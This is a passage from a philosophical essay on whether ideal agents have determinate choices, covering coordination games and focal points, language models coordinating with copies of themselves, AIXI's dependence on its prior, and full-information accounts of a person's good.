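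|---|---|
| pick any object | 1/10 |
| pick any triangle | 1/9 |
| choose the circle | 1 |

Described like this, the problem is a version of Hi-Lo, and choosing the circle is the payoff-dominant equilibrium. This explains why the circle seems obvious, but only if the players can't single out a triangle. An ideal agent could describe each triangle by its exact distance from the edges of the page. If both players can do this, and both know it, then both marking a particular triangle gives them as good a chance of a match as both marking the circle. The theory therefore becomes less helpful as the players get better at describing the picture.

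Even when the theory turns a problem into Hi-Lo, the players still need a reason to play High. Sugden and Bacharach each developed Hodgson's work into a theory of *team reasoning*. A player who reasons this way asks "What should we do?" instead of "What should I do, given what I expect of you?" They look for the combination of acts that best achieves the group's aim, and if there is exactly one, they do their part in it. The footballers' coach reasoned this way. Team reasoning recommends High in Hi-Lo. It also recommends hunting the stag in the stag hunt, if the hunters' aim is to do as well as possible together.

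Team reasoning can also recommend an option that looks worse. Suppose that meeting at either of two indistinguishable restaurants is worth 10 to each player, and meeting at a café is worth 9. If both players head for a restaurant, they have only an even chance of meeting, so the team should choose the café. Faillo, Smerilli and Sugden tested games with this structure in *Bounded best-response and collective-optimality reasoning in coordination games* (2017). They found that people were more likely to reason as a team if the team's best equilibrium had more equal payoffs than the others, and less likely if both players would have preferred the others.

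The main difficulty with team reasoning is that someone who hunts the stag because it is best for the pair gets nothing if their partner thinks individually and hunts hares. The hunter therefore needs some assurance about how the partner reasons, so the choice again depends on beliefs about the other player. This is less worrying in Hi-Lo, where nobody has anything to gain from playing Low unless they expect the other to play it. I find it hard to accept that two perfectly rational players might end up with 1 each, or nothing, when both could see that they could have 2. We could say that ideal agents reason as a team in such cases, but this would add a requirement that doesn't follow from maximising one's own expected utility. It still wouldn't get the two people in New York to the same place, since a team has no reason to prefer Grand Central to the laundry.

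### What people do when they try to match

People often coordinate on answers they wouldn't otherwise have given. Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994), in *The Nature of Salience*, gave two groups the same tasks. One group could answer as they liked, and the other tried to give the same answer as an unknown partner. Asked to name a flower, 35% of the first group said rose, compared with 67% of the second. Asked for a boy's name, 9% of the first group said John, compared with 50% of the second.

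The most common number among people who answered freely was 7, chosen by 11%. Among those trying to match another person's answer, 40% chose 1. If they had just been guessing what people usually say, their best answer would have been 7. They seem to have looked for a rule that would pick out one number, and 1 is the smallest positive whole number, as Econlib's *Thomas Schelling* notes in describing a similar game.

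Coordination becomes much harder if the players prefer to match on different options. Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008), in *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, asked people in Chicago to choose between the Sears Tower and a less famous skyscraper. When matching on either building paid both players $100, 90% chose the Sears Tower, so two randomly chosen people would match 82% of the time.

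In a laboratory version, players chose between X and Y, and X was more salient. The researchers varied how much each player would get.

| Payoffs to players 1 and 2 if both choose X | If both choose Y | Player 1s choosing X | Player 2s choosing X | Chance of a match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5, $5 | $5, $5 | 76% | 76% | 64% |
| $5, $5.10 | $5.10, $5 | 78% | 28% | 38% |
| $5, $6 | $6, $5 | 33% | 61% | 46% |
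| $5, $10 | $10, $5 | 36% | 60% | 47% |

Even a difference of ten cents made people do worse than if they had tossed coins. Most players chose the option that paid their partner more, so player 1s tended to choose X and player 2s Y. When the difference was a dollar or more, most players chose the option that paid them more, and again they tended to fail to match. They would all have done better by ignoring the difference and choosing X.

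Parravano and Poulsen (2015) found that raising the stakes increased coordination on the salient option when the payoffs were equal, but not when they were unequal. People presumably think harder when more is at stake, so this result suggests that thinking harder doesn't help much when the players prefer different options.

### Language models playing copies of themselves

AI agents also have to coordinate without communicating, and researchers can give them more time to think or pair them with exact copies. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) gave more than 20 models questions that earlier researchers had asked people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Those people had answered under three instructions: pick an answer, guess what someone else picked, or try to match a partner. The score is the chance that two randomly chosen people agree, multiplied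 by the number of options, so random choices score about 1.

| | Pick | Guess | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in Amsterdam | 1.12 | 1.27 | 1.85 |
| People in Nottingham | 1.20 | 1.98 | 2.18 |

On a question with five options, a score of 2.18 would mean that two people agree about 44% of the time. When the researchers pooled the answers of seven open models from three families, the models did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions but clearly worse on the Nottingham questions. Models did better with others from the same family; Llama models, for example, scored 2.50 on the Nottingham questions when trying to match.

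More reasoning didn't help. The model GPT-oss-120B often wrote long justifications and then chose the first option on the list. That option was a poor focal point because the researchers had shuffled the lists.

In one question, the options were Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario. People trying to match each other mostly chose Florida and scored 2.88. Models advised to choose the option that differed most from the rest nearly always chose Ontario, the only one outside the United States, and scored 2.86. Each group could therefore match among themselves about equally often, but a person and a model would usually have chosen differently.

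In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) told each of 13 models that it was playing a copy of itself. The copies played once, without communicating. Scores ranged from −1 for the worst possible joint result to 1 for the best, and 0 meant the copies did as well as in the worst equilibrium in which both use the same strategy. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 1 in five of the seven types of two-player game. Many smaller models also did well in games where the players had to choose the same thing.

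But several of the smaller models scored below −0.5 in games where the players had to choose different things. Playing with a copy that thinks the same way is a handicap in these games, as it was for the two friends who needed only one umbrella between them. Being identical also helped less in teams of four to six players, which the researchers tested only with the open models. When each player had three options, nearly all of these models did worse than the equilibrium in most types of game.

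### What a player's own utility function can settle

A player's utility function alone settles what to do in some games. If one act is best whatever the other players do, a utility maximiser who follows causal decision theory will choose it without having to predict their choices. In most of the games here, the best act depends on what the others do, so the player also needs probabilities for their choices.

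With ordinary people, those probabilities can come from experience. Someone visiting New York in the 1950s who knew Yale students had good evidence that the other person would go to Grand Central, so under the expected utility rule they would have gone there too. A visitor today with the same utility function would have less reason to go there, and neither visitor would be making a mistake.

Two ideal agents who know only that they are both ideal have no such evidence. We could build a convention into the definition by stipulating that all ideal agents own the same authoritative book. This would settle what they do, but it would add something beyond what they want and how well they reason. Without the convention, the description "an ideal agent that wants only to meet the other" fits both an agent that goes to Grand Central and one that goes to the laundry. Unlike a shopper choosing between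 two identical tins, each agent loses the only thing it wanted if the other chooses differently.

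## AIXI, an ideal agent whose behaviour depends on its starting beliefs

Two strangers trying to meet in New York are uncertain only about each other's choices, but an agent in an unknown world also needs beliefs about what its own actions will do before it has any evidence. In 2000 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter published an equation for an agent, which he called AIXI, that starts with a very general set of such beliefs and then maximises its expected reward. AIXI is the best-known attempt to define an ideal agent mathematically. In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Hutter (2012) says that the agent is "completely defined" and so is more than a framework with gaps to fill in later.

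### The equation, term by term

At each step AIXI takes an action and receives an observation and a reward, which is a number from 0 to 1. A *policy* is a plan that gives an action for every history the agent might have. AIXI follows the policy π with the highest value of

V(π) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)) × R(π, q)

Each q is a computer program that might be the agent's environment. Hutter assumes that some program could simulate the environment, but doesn't assume which one. The sum covers every program that fits everything AIXI has done and observed so far. AIXI learns by excluding programs that would have produced different observations.

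ℓ(q) is the length of the program in bits. Each extra bit halves a program's weight, so a program that is 10 bits longer than another counts 1,024 times less. Ray Solomonoff had used weights of this kind in 1964 to predict sequences. They give AIXI its prior, and they express a preference for simple explanations.

R(π, q) is the total reward that the policy π would earn from now on if q were the environment. Reward serves as the utility function here. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) extends AIXI to more general utility functions.

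The equation avoids several of the gaps in earlier cases. AIXI ranks every policy, though two policies can tie. Unlike Eve with her apple, it also has a best policy, because rewards have a ceiling and the agent has finitely many actions and observations at each step. But the equation also depends on the choice of programming language, which is easy to miss, because a program's length varies with the language.

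### The machine that measures length

Hutter measures a program's length on a *universal machine*, a computer that can run any other computer's programs once it has instructions for translating them. There are infinitely many universal machines, and a program that is short on one can be long on another, just as a task may take one line in Python and twenty in LISP.

The *invariance theorem* limits how much the choice of machine matters. To run a Python program on a LISP machine, you can put a Python interpreter in front of the program. If the interpreter is c bits long, no Python program needs more than c extra bits on the LISP machine, however long the program is. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) proves this for all machines that can imitate any other machine by adding a fixed number of bits to its programs.

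For someone predicting a sequence, a fixed difference in bits is often tolerable. When Solomonoff's method predicts a sequence that a program generates, the number of mistakes is at most a constant times the length of the shortest such program. Changing the machine therefore changes this limit by a fixed amount, which matters less as the sequence gets longer. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) finds a similar result for learned predictors that only approximate the method. But the constants can be large, because a difference of c bits can multiply part of the error limit by 4^c, which is about a million for 10 bits.

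The constant also depends on the choice of the two machines. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, points out that for a given sequence, the difference in complexity can be anything, depending on which machines you choose. You could build a universal machine that encodes a long program of your choice as a single bit.

A predictor can recover from bad starting beliefs because it sees what comes next whatever it predicted, whereas an agent sees only what follows the actions it takes.

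### Two buttons

Suppose an agent has ruled out all but two programs. It can press one of two buttons each day, and receives a reward.

| | Left button | Right button |
|---|---|---|
| Open world | 0.3 that day | 1 that day |
| Trap world | 0.3 that day | 0 that day and every day afterwards, whatever it presses |

On one universal machine, the program for the trap world is two bits shorter than the program for the open world. It therefore has four times the weight, and the agent starts out 80% confident that it is in the trap world. Pressing right would bring an average of

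0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.2

a day, and pressing left brings 0.3, so the agent presses left. Both worlds predicted a reward of 0.3, so its new probability for the trap world is

0.8 × 1 / (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 1) = 0.8

which is what it was before. The agent faces the same choice the next day and presses left again. After a thousand days it has made no false predictions, and it is still 80% confident that the right button is a disaster.

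On another universal machine the two programs are equally long. An agent that uses this machine expects an average of 0.5 from pressing right, so it presses right on the first day. It then gets 1 a day for the rest of its life in the open world and nothing in the trap world, while the first agent gets 0.3 a day in either. Both agents want only reward, start with the same evidence and calculate perfectly. They behave differently because the programs' lengths differ by two bits on the first agent's machine.

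### Making AIXI obey any rule

Hutter had hoped that the optimality theorems for prediction and decision could be extended to AIXI. In *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009), he wrote that this would make AIXI the first "parameterless" model of an optimal rational agent in any computable environment.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that there can be no invariance theorem for AIXI. Their main construction is a *dogmatic prior*, which works like the two buttons but covers every computable environment. For any policy that a computer could carry out, such as always doing nothing, we can define a world that behaves like the usual mixture of all environments as long as the agent obeys the policy. Once the agent disobeys, it gets a reward of 0 forever, which Leike and Hutter call going to hell.

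If the prior gives this world 100 times the weight of the usual mixture, the agent is about 99% confident that disobedience leads to hell. Even if disobeying would bring the highest possible reward in the remaining 1% of cases, its expected reward is less than 0.01. So the agent obeys for as long as it expects more than 0.01 from obeying. Obeying never reduces its confidence in hell, because both hypotheses predict the same observations for an obedient agent.

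The sum still includes all the ordinary environments, so this is a legitimate universal prior and some universal machine produces it. Leike and Hutter calculate that this machine needs only about 7 extra bits to run any program from the original machine.

A dogmatic AIXI can do worse than random guessing. Suppose it gets a reward of 1 for each bit of a sequence it predicts correctly and 0 for each mistake. A dogmatic prior can make it follow a policy that gets only every third bit right, whereas tossing a coin would get about half of them right.

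If the agent has a finite lifetime, then for any policy, some universal prior makes following it the only optimal behaviour. This resembles Rohin Shah's argument that any behaviour maximises some utility function, except that here the utility function stays the same and the prior changes. Another prior makes every policy optimal. The machine that defines this prior in effect scrambles the agent's actions at random before they reach the environment, so the agent expects the same result from every action. Nothing scrambles its actions in the real world, so how it breaks these ties could matter enormously.

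### In what sense AIXI is the best agent

According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), no agent has a higher expected reward than AIXI on average over all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior. Shane Legg and Hutter proposed this average as a measure of intelligence. But the result depends on taking the weights from the same machine that AIXI uses. If they come from a different machine, AIXI's score can be almost as low as possible. For some choices of machine, an agent that does nothing scores close to the maximum.

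A standard without weights would avoid this. A policy is *Pareto optimal* if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Hutter had proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, but Leike and Hutter showed that every other policy is too. If a rival policy does better than yours in some environment, there must be a first point at which the two act differently. Some computable environment leads both to that point, then gives a reward of 1 for ever after your policy's action and 0 for ever after any other. The rival does worse there, so it doesn't do at least as well as yours in every environment. This argument works for any policy, however foolish, because the set of all computable environments includes one that rewards its choice.

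### Whether evidence permits only one belief

Philosophers disagree about whether the two agents with the buttons could both be rational. Roger White argued in 2005 for *uniqueness*, the view that a body of evidence permits only one rational attitude to any proposition. *Permissivists* think the same evidence sometimes permits more than one. If White is right, at most one of the agents has a rational degree of confidence that it is in the trap world.

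The philosophy blog *Nothing on my mind* (2019) summarises one of White's arguments, that permissivism would make belief capricious. If the evidence permitted two opposite beliefs, you could switch from one to the other without noticing anything new and be just as rational. White compares this to taking a pill that gives you one of the beliefs at random.

A permissivist can reply that the agents don't see their own beliefs this way. Suppose the first agent could take a pill that reduced its confidence in the trap world to 50%. It would then press right, which, according to its current beliefs, brings an average of 0.2 a day instead of 0.3. So it has a good reason not to take the pill, even if it admits that the second agent isn't making a mistake.

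*Impermissive Bayesianism* considers the demand that evidence alone should fix everything a person believes. A Bayesian's beliefs depend on their evidence and their prior, so the demand means that only one prior is rational. According to Sterkenburg, the established Bayesian view, which goes back to Ramsey, Bruno de Finetti and Savage, is that rationality requires coherent probabilities and a rule for updating them, but doesn't constrain the prior.

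In *Do Great Minds Really Think Alike?*, Willard-Kyle (2016) defends an extreme permissivism, on which two people with the same evidence may rationally reach contradictory beliefs. Part of the argument is that people with different interests needn't endorse all the same hypotheses. That part doesn't directly apply to the two agents, who have identical interests and differ only in how they measure simplicity.

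If uniqueness is true, the ideal agent could have one definite prior that nobody has found yet, but White's argument doesn't show which prior that is. Treating every possibility as equally likely wouldn't identify it, because the result would depend on how the agent divided up the possibilities, as it did when the farmer counted summers. Imprecise probabilities wouldn't help either, since an agent that kept both priors would still need a rule for choosing a button.

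### Looking for a natural machine

Nobody would give AIXI a dogmatic prior by accident, because the forbidden actions have to be built into it. One could therefore object that the results apply only to unnatural machines and that ordinary ones would be fine.

In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, Müller tried to make "natural" precise by imagining universal machines that imitate one another at random, with short translation programs more likely than long ones. An unnatural machine should be hard to imitate, so the process should seldom reach it. If each machine's share of the time settled down in the long run, the shares would be an unbiased set of weights, but they never settle.

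One could instead require a machine to have short translations to and from a reference machine, but someone would still have to choose the reference machine. Averaging over all universal machines also requires a choice, because each machine must be given a weight. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) finds that this averaging gives the same class of priors as using the machines one at a time.

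*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) suggests agreeing on a "Schelling point" (focal point) machine. It says the specific choice then matters little, provided the machine has short programs for certain purposes. This is sensible for researchers who want to compare their results. But Grand Central was a good place to go because the other person would go there too, whereas agreeing on a language in which traps have short programs doesn't make an environment more likely to contain a trap.

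Requiring a natural machine rules out the most extreme cases, since a simple, familiar language is unlikely to make an agent do nothing for its whole life. It is much less clear that all reasonable languages would agree to within two bits about the two buttons. Sterkenburg adds that the theory justifies all machines equally, so any argument for one of them goes beyond the theory and looks like an argument for a particular assumption about the world.

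### Agents that explore

Another response is to change the agent so that it eventually corrects a bad prior. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) describe a standard for such an agent called *strong optimality in the limit*, which requires that in every computable environment, the agent's expected reward approach the highest that any agent could expect from the same position. *Weak* optimality requires this only on average over time. AIXI doesn't meet even the weak standard, because a bad prior can permanently stop it from exploring.

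Some agents do meet one of these standards. *Thompson sampling* picks a world at random according to the agent's current probabilities, acts for a while as if that world were real, and then picks again. With the first agent's prior, it has a 20% chance of picking the open world each time, so after 20 rounds the chance that it hasn't pressed right is only about 1%. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016) proves that the method's expected shortfall shrinks to zero over time. Inq, the agent in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019), explores more often when it expects to learn more, and is strongly optimal if it looks only a limited distance ahead.

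*A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) describes a newer agent, AIQI, that predicts its future rewards directly instead of modelling the environment. It takes a random action at a small fixed rate. Kim and Lee prove that AIQI can come arbitrarily close to strong optimality if the predictors it considers include the correct one.

These agents press the right button to find out what it does, even if it is a trap that leaves them with no reward for the rest of their lives. They still count as optimal in the limit because, once they are trapped, no policy could do better. Cohen and colleagues prove more generally that, unless an environment offers nearly maximal rewards forever, a strongly optimal agent will eventually either cause any given event or lose the ability to cause it. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up destroyed or incapacitated.

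Optimality in the limit also doesn't determine how an agent behaves over any finite time. An agent could press left for a billion days before it began to explore and still meet the standard. Thompson sampling and Inq would also behave differently from each other, even with the same starting beliefs.

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, leave exploration to a trusted mentor. Their agent considers it possible that something new will bring a huge penalty, although real rewards are never below 0. If the penalty is 100, even a 2% chance of it makes pressing right worth

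0.98 × 1 − 0.02 × 100 = −1.02

so the agent won't try it alone. At random times it hands control to a mentor, with a probability of 10% at step 1,000 and 1% at step 1,000,000. It also does so whenever its own prospects look bad enough. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that in the long run it does about as well as its best mentor or better. This is a more attractive design than reckless exploration, but two such agents with different mentors may behave differently, so the mentors have become another input.

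### An agent outside its own world

AIXI's equation treats actions as coming from outside the environment. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, repeat a common comparison of AIXI to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't think the game is simulating them. AIXI could learn that hammers break computers, but its equation assumes that it will keep choosing actions in the same way after a hammer hits the computer it runs on.

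*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) surveys what changes when an agent is part of its world. Such an agent has to use models small enough to fit inside the world they describe, and to reason about itself as a physical thing with parts that can change. AIXI can't do this even in principle, because it considers only computable environments and its own reasoning is not computable, so none of its hypotheses describes a world that contains AIXI.

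The most direct repair is to let the agent predict its actions and observations together, as products of the same laws. Wyeth and Hutter call this *joint AIXI*. They show that it can fail to learn a very simple world, in which each observation copies the agent's last action. For some sequences of actions, its confidence that the copying will continue never settles at 100%. They don't know whether joint AIXI would ever choose such a sequence. A correction to its probabilities removes the problem in worlds without chance.

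The original AIXI considers only what its actions cause. Joint AIXI also treats its actions as evidence about which laws are true, much as evidential decision theory does in Newcomb's problem. So making the agent part of the world brings back the dispute over whether to take one box or both.

Wyeth and Hutter prefer a version that uses a *reflective oracle*, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs, including programs that use the device. An agent with this device can consider worlds that contain agents like itself. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) applies related ideas to several agents reasoning about one another. All of these agents still depend on their priors. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), which develops a theory of universal agents that are part of their universe, repeats the warning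 that a dogmatic prior can keep AIXI from ever acting optimally.

### An agent that no computer can run

Even a computer with unlimited computing power could not run AIXI if it had to finish each calculation. The philosopher Hilary Putnam's 1963 argument shows why. Suppose a computable method predicts sequences of 0s and 1s by giving the probability that the next bit is 1. A computer can then generate a sequence in which each bit is 0 if that probability is above 50% and 1 otherwise. The method never gives the correct next bit more than a 50% chance, so it never learns the sequence. Solomonoff's method learns every computable sequence, so it cannot be computable.

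A computer can still approximate Solomonoff's predictions with guesses that converge to the correct values, though it can't tell how close any guess is. Sterkenburg doubts that this gives much guidance, because any prediction method that a computer can run counts as an approximation to Solomonoff's for some choice of universal machine. The advice to approximate Solomonoff's predictions therefore rules out almost no methods until someone has chosen the machine.

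Approximation also brings back the problem of the untried button. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (Suwandi, 2026) studies agents that plan with a learned model. Training can make the model perfectly accurate about the actions in its training data without constraining its predictions about other actions. An agent that seeks the highest predicted reward may then favour the very actions whose rewards the model overestimates.

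### Uncertainty about logic

AIXI needs no probabilities for mathematical facts, because its equation assumes that AIXI already knows what every program will do. Philosophers call this *logical omniscience*. A real reasoner can know the definition of π and still have no idea whether its 10¹⁰⁰th digit is a 7. A probability of about 10% seems sensible, but the ordinary rules of probability require 0 or 1 for anything that logic settles.

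*Logical Induction* (2016) presents a computable method for assigning probabilities to such statements and improving them over time. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) explains the method as a market. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing otherwise, and the reasoner's probability is the price at which it will buy or sell a share. The reasoner is a *logical inductor* if, roughly, no trader who uses an efficient strategy and risks a limited amount can make unlimited profits from it.

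Suppose the reasoner kept valuing shares at 50 cents when each pays $1 if a particular distant digit of π is a 7. If about a tenth of the digits are 7s, a trader could sell a share in each digit at that price and make about 40 cents per share on average. To avoid unlimited losses, the reasoner must lower its prices towards 10 cents long before it can calculate the digits. Logical inductors also learn to have accurate beliefs about their own current beliefs, which an agent needs if it is part of the world it reasons about.

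This replaces logical omniscience with a standard that a computer can meet, but many different reasoners meet it. If a logical inductor's prices for the first million days are changed in any way, it is still a logical inductor, because a limited amount of bad trading can't give anyone unlimited profits. Two logical inductors could therefore put very different prices on the same digit tomorrow, and agents who bet according to those prices would take opposite sides.

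## The fully informed adviser, and whether a person has one ideal self

Unlike AIXI, which pursues reward however much it learns about the world, people often want different things once they know more. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, but the marriage would be bad for her because, unknown to her, they are incompatible and would be unhappy together.

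Many philosophers have therefore held that what is good for a person depends on what they would want if they were fully informed. If so, a person's ideal self could settle what is good for them. In the earlier cases, learning more or thinking faster mostly left an agent's basic preferences unchanged, and the choice was unsettled for some other reason, such as an unspecified prior. Here, making the agent ideal can itself change what it wants, and different ways of making it ideal may lead to different preferences.

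### From informed wants to advice

In 1979 Richard Brandt proposed testing desires by asking which would survive if a person repeatedly and vividly brought the relevant facts to mind. On the simplest theory of this kind, something is good for you if your informed self would want it. You may want to drink from a glass because you think it contains water. If it contains bleach, your informed self wouldn't want to drink from it.

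A LessWrong article co-written by the pseudonymous crazy88 explains why this doesn't quite work. If you want to see a film, it would be good for you to look up when it starts, but your informed self already knows and so has no desire to look it up. In 1986 Peter Railton avoided this problem by asking what your informed self would want you to want, given your actual situation. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, calls this the advice model.

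Michael Smith applied the same idea to reasons for action. In an example he took from Gary Watson, a squash player has lost so badly that he wants to hit his opponent with the racket. A perfectly rational version of him would walk over and shake hands. But the actual player would probably lose control if he got that close, so his ideal self would want him to leave the court.

The person must also be able to receive the advice and care about it. Shemmer argues that what your informed self could reasonably want you to want depends on what it could reliably convey to you. Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, calls the informed self an "Ideal Advisor" and doubts that people would always care what it wanted for them. In a review of her article, Norlin (1995) gives the example of someone who freely points out her friends' faults. Her adviser must empathise with her friends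 to understand how this hurts them. But if she lacks empathy herself, the adviser's wishes may not move her, just as someone who hates chocolate need not order chocolate pie merely because an imaginary self who loves chocolate wants her to.

### A monastery or a city

Rosati discusses the choice between a religious and a secular life. Suppose Clare has to choose between entering a monastery and taking a job in a big city. She cares about stillness, which she weights at 40%, and adventure, which she weights at 60%. The monastery scores 10 for stillness and 0 for adventure, and the city scores the reverse, so the monastery is worth 4 to her and the city 6. Her preferences have no gaps, but she has never lived either life. Suppose also that nobody can appreciate either life without living it. Her adviser therefore has to find out what both are like.

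One way is for the adviser to know everything at once. This works for facts such as the hours of prayer or the salary, but Rosati thinks that fully appreciating a life takes a certain sort of person. Unlike choosing peach ice cream over licorice, choosing a life of sympathetic attention to others over one of resolute obtuseness changes your tastes, because you develop some sensibilities and stifle others. Clare's adviser would have to find the daily prayers absorbing, as a contented nun does, and also tedious, as a restless city-dweller might. As Norlin puts Rosati's point, such an adviser would have to be so much of a chameleon that it had no personality of its own with which to prefer either life. He adds, fairly, that she doesn't prove such a being impossible, but even if it is possible, it is hard to see what would make it a version of Clare.

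Or the adviser could live one life after the other. Sobel objected in 1994 that some experiences prevent you from having others properly. Someone who has kissed many people can't find out what a different first kiss would have been like. Similarly, an adviser who had spent forty years in the monastery would arrive in the city as a former nun, which isn't the life Clare is considering.

The first life may also change how much the adviser cares about stillness. Suppose that living in the monastery moves the adviser's weight on stillness halfway to 80%, and living in the city moves it halfway to 20%. If the monastery comes first, the weight goes from 40% to 60% and back to 40%, so the adviser recommends the city. If the city comes first, the weight goes from 40% to 30% and then to 55%, so the adviser recommends the monastery. Both advisers start with Clare's preferences, live the same two lives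 and make no mistakes. More experience wouldn't make them agree, because if they kept alternating between the two lives for ever, each would always favour the life it had just finished.

Sobel thought the most promising method was to erase the adviser's memory between lives and restore all the memories at the end. The adviser then begins each life as Clare would, with a weight of 40%. But it ends the monastic life with a weight of 60% and the city life with a weight of 30%, so it favours whichever life it is living. The table compares these results with the results of living the two lives in sequence.

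| What the adviser has lived through | Weight on stillness | Monastery | City |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monastery, then city | 40% | 4 | 6 |
| City, then monastery | 55% | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| Monastery, with no memory of the city | 60% | 6 | 4 |
| City, with no memory of the monastery | 30% | 3 | 7 |

When the memories come back, the adviser has to combine the last two rows. Averaging them gives a weight of 45%, which favours the city. But if the monastic memories count for more than twice as much as the others, perhaps because decades of silence leave a deeper impression, the result favours the monastery. Clare's starting preferences don't determine how much each set of memories should count.

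Sobel's own objection, as crazy88 explains it, is that suddenly remembering a life may be very unlike living it. The restored adviser would remember both the monastery and the city, and so might misjudge what the monastery was like for a nun with no memory of the city. Sobel also worried that the process could drive the adviser insane. One could require the adviser to stay sane, but anyone who could stay sane through it might be too different from Clare to speak for her.

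Even a sane adviser might give terrible advice. After experiencing so much, it could see Clare's ordinary life the way we might see living with severe brain damage, and conclude that she would be better off dead. Sobel, quoted in Murphy (1999), says the limits idealisation removes "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value".

The halfway rule is only an illustration. If Clare's weights never changed, every method would give her the same advice. Some people's weights probably are that stable for some choices, but this seems least likely when they are choosing a whole way of life.

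### Why idealise at all

In 2005 David Enoch asked why anyone who thinks a person's good depends on that person's desires should want to improve the desires first. Sobel explains the challenge with Enoch's example of a watch. Changing the watch's battery makes sense if you want to know the time, because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If whatever the watch showed were the correct time, a new battery would be pointless. Likewise, informing Clare's desires makes sense if they help her detect which life is good for her. It is less clear why her desires should be informed if they are what make a life good for her.

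An obvious answer is that a theory based on actual desires gives the wrong result in cases like the sweetheart. Enoch thinks this isn't enough, because a theory needs a rationale beyond giving the answers we already wanted. David Lewis had pointed out that people try to imagine their options fully before deciding what is good. Enoch replies that they do this because they believe, perhaps falsely, that there are independent facts about value to discover. He concedes that his argument doesn't affect someone who rejects this belief and openly proposes a revised idea of value.

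Sobel answers that the informed desires do respond to an independent fact, but only one about what each option would be like. He compares this to testing which ice cream someone likes best. The tester may have them cleanse their palate between flavours without having any view about which flavour should win. If you want something only because you have a false picture of it, then in a sense you don't really want *it*. Sobel adds that people trying to rig a theory would be unlikely to choose an adviser whose wishes are so difficult to know.

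This is a good reason to inform desires, and it explains the sweetheart and bleach cases. It helps Clare less. She can't remove the effects of forty years in a monastery, and Sobel accepts that an idealisation loses this justification to the extent that it can't forecast accurately. Even two advisers with equally accurate pictures of both lives could give stillness different weights. Enoch wasn't satisfied either, and replied in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

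Donald Hubin relies on what people actually want for its own sake, not on imaginary desires, and uses information only to find ways of getting it. On this view, Clare's weight stays at 40%, and she should move to the city. That answer is definite, but it makes anything the monastery could have taught her about the value of stillness irrelevant.

One could also say that Clare's good doesn't depend on her desires at all, and an adviser could then simply detect it. But her good might have nothing to do with anything that moves her. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, calls the link between a person's good and their motivations undeniably attractive, and asks why people would care about their own good without it.

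### Whether the ideal selves would agree

The method wouldn't matter if every proper method led to the same result. Smith held that all fully rational agents would converge on the same desires about what to do in any given situation. Full rationality, for him, includes true beliefs and a coherent, unified set of desires. He thought that when people argue about what someone has reason to do, they assume the answer doesn't depend on who is asking. He accepted that if rational agents wouldn't converge, there would be no reasons of the kind people argue about.

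Clare's advisers don't converge, although each has true beliefs and a complete, consistent ranking. Smith could say that at least one of them isn't yet fully rational, but he would then need a standard of rationality that favours a particular weight on stillness. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues in an essay on the limits of idealised values that anyone who follows Hume should have expected this difficulty. If the facts you know now can't settle what to want for its own sake, learning all the other facts won't settle it either.

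Jaffro, in *Are moral reasons response-dependent?*, raises another difficulty for Smith. Some philosophers compare desirability to colour, so that something is desirable if it appeals to people in ideal conditions, much as something is yellow if it looks yellow to normal viewers in good light. Jaffro objects that responsible agents appreciate values in the light of many considerations, which is not how they respond to colours. In Clare's case, the disagreement is about how to weigh two considerations against each other.

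A more modest reply is to accept only the verdicts that all the ideal selves share. Suppose Clare could also stay in her home town, which scores 2 for stillness and 2 for adventure. Every adviser in the table prefers both the monastery and the city to staying, so she shouldn't stay. This advice is useful enough to make idealising worthwhile even if the advisers disagree about much else. But they disagree about the monastery and the city, so this reply leaves those two unranked, even though Clare clearly preferred the city before she was idealised.

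The views that a person's ideal selves share also depend on which selves count as ideal. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods and turns its readers into egoists. If full information includes the experience of reading it, some of an altruist's ideal selves will be egoists, and they won't agree with the others that she should give to charity. One might exclude any influence that could have persuaded her of any view at all, but this would also exclude influences that hardly anyone considers brainwashing. For example, people tend to become attached to whichever town they grow up in.

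Carlsmith imagines being advised by a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This adviser wants to fill the world with patterns of light bouncing between tiny machines, and can't explain their appeal to anyone with a human brain. Carlsmith would rather create a world of happy puppies, which the adviser calls a ridiculous mistake. Perhaps the adviser understands something precious that he can't, or perhaps it has just become alien to him. He can't check its wishes against anything else, because they are supposed to determine what is valuable for him.

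Perhaps the person should decide which idealisation has authority. If Clare trusts the adviser who lived in the city first, she should enter the monastery. But she might be torn between methods of idealisation too, or choose one that would keep her ignorant. Carlsmith also asks why a person's opinions about these methods should overrule the other things they care about.

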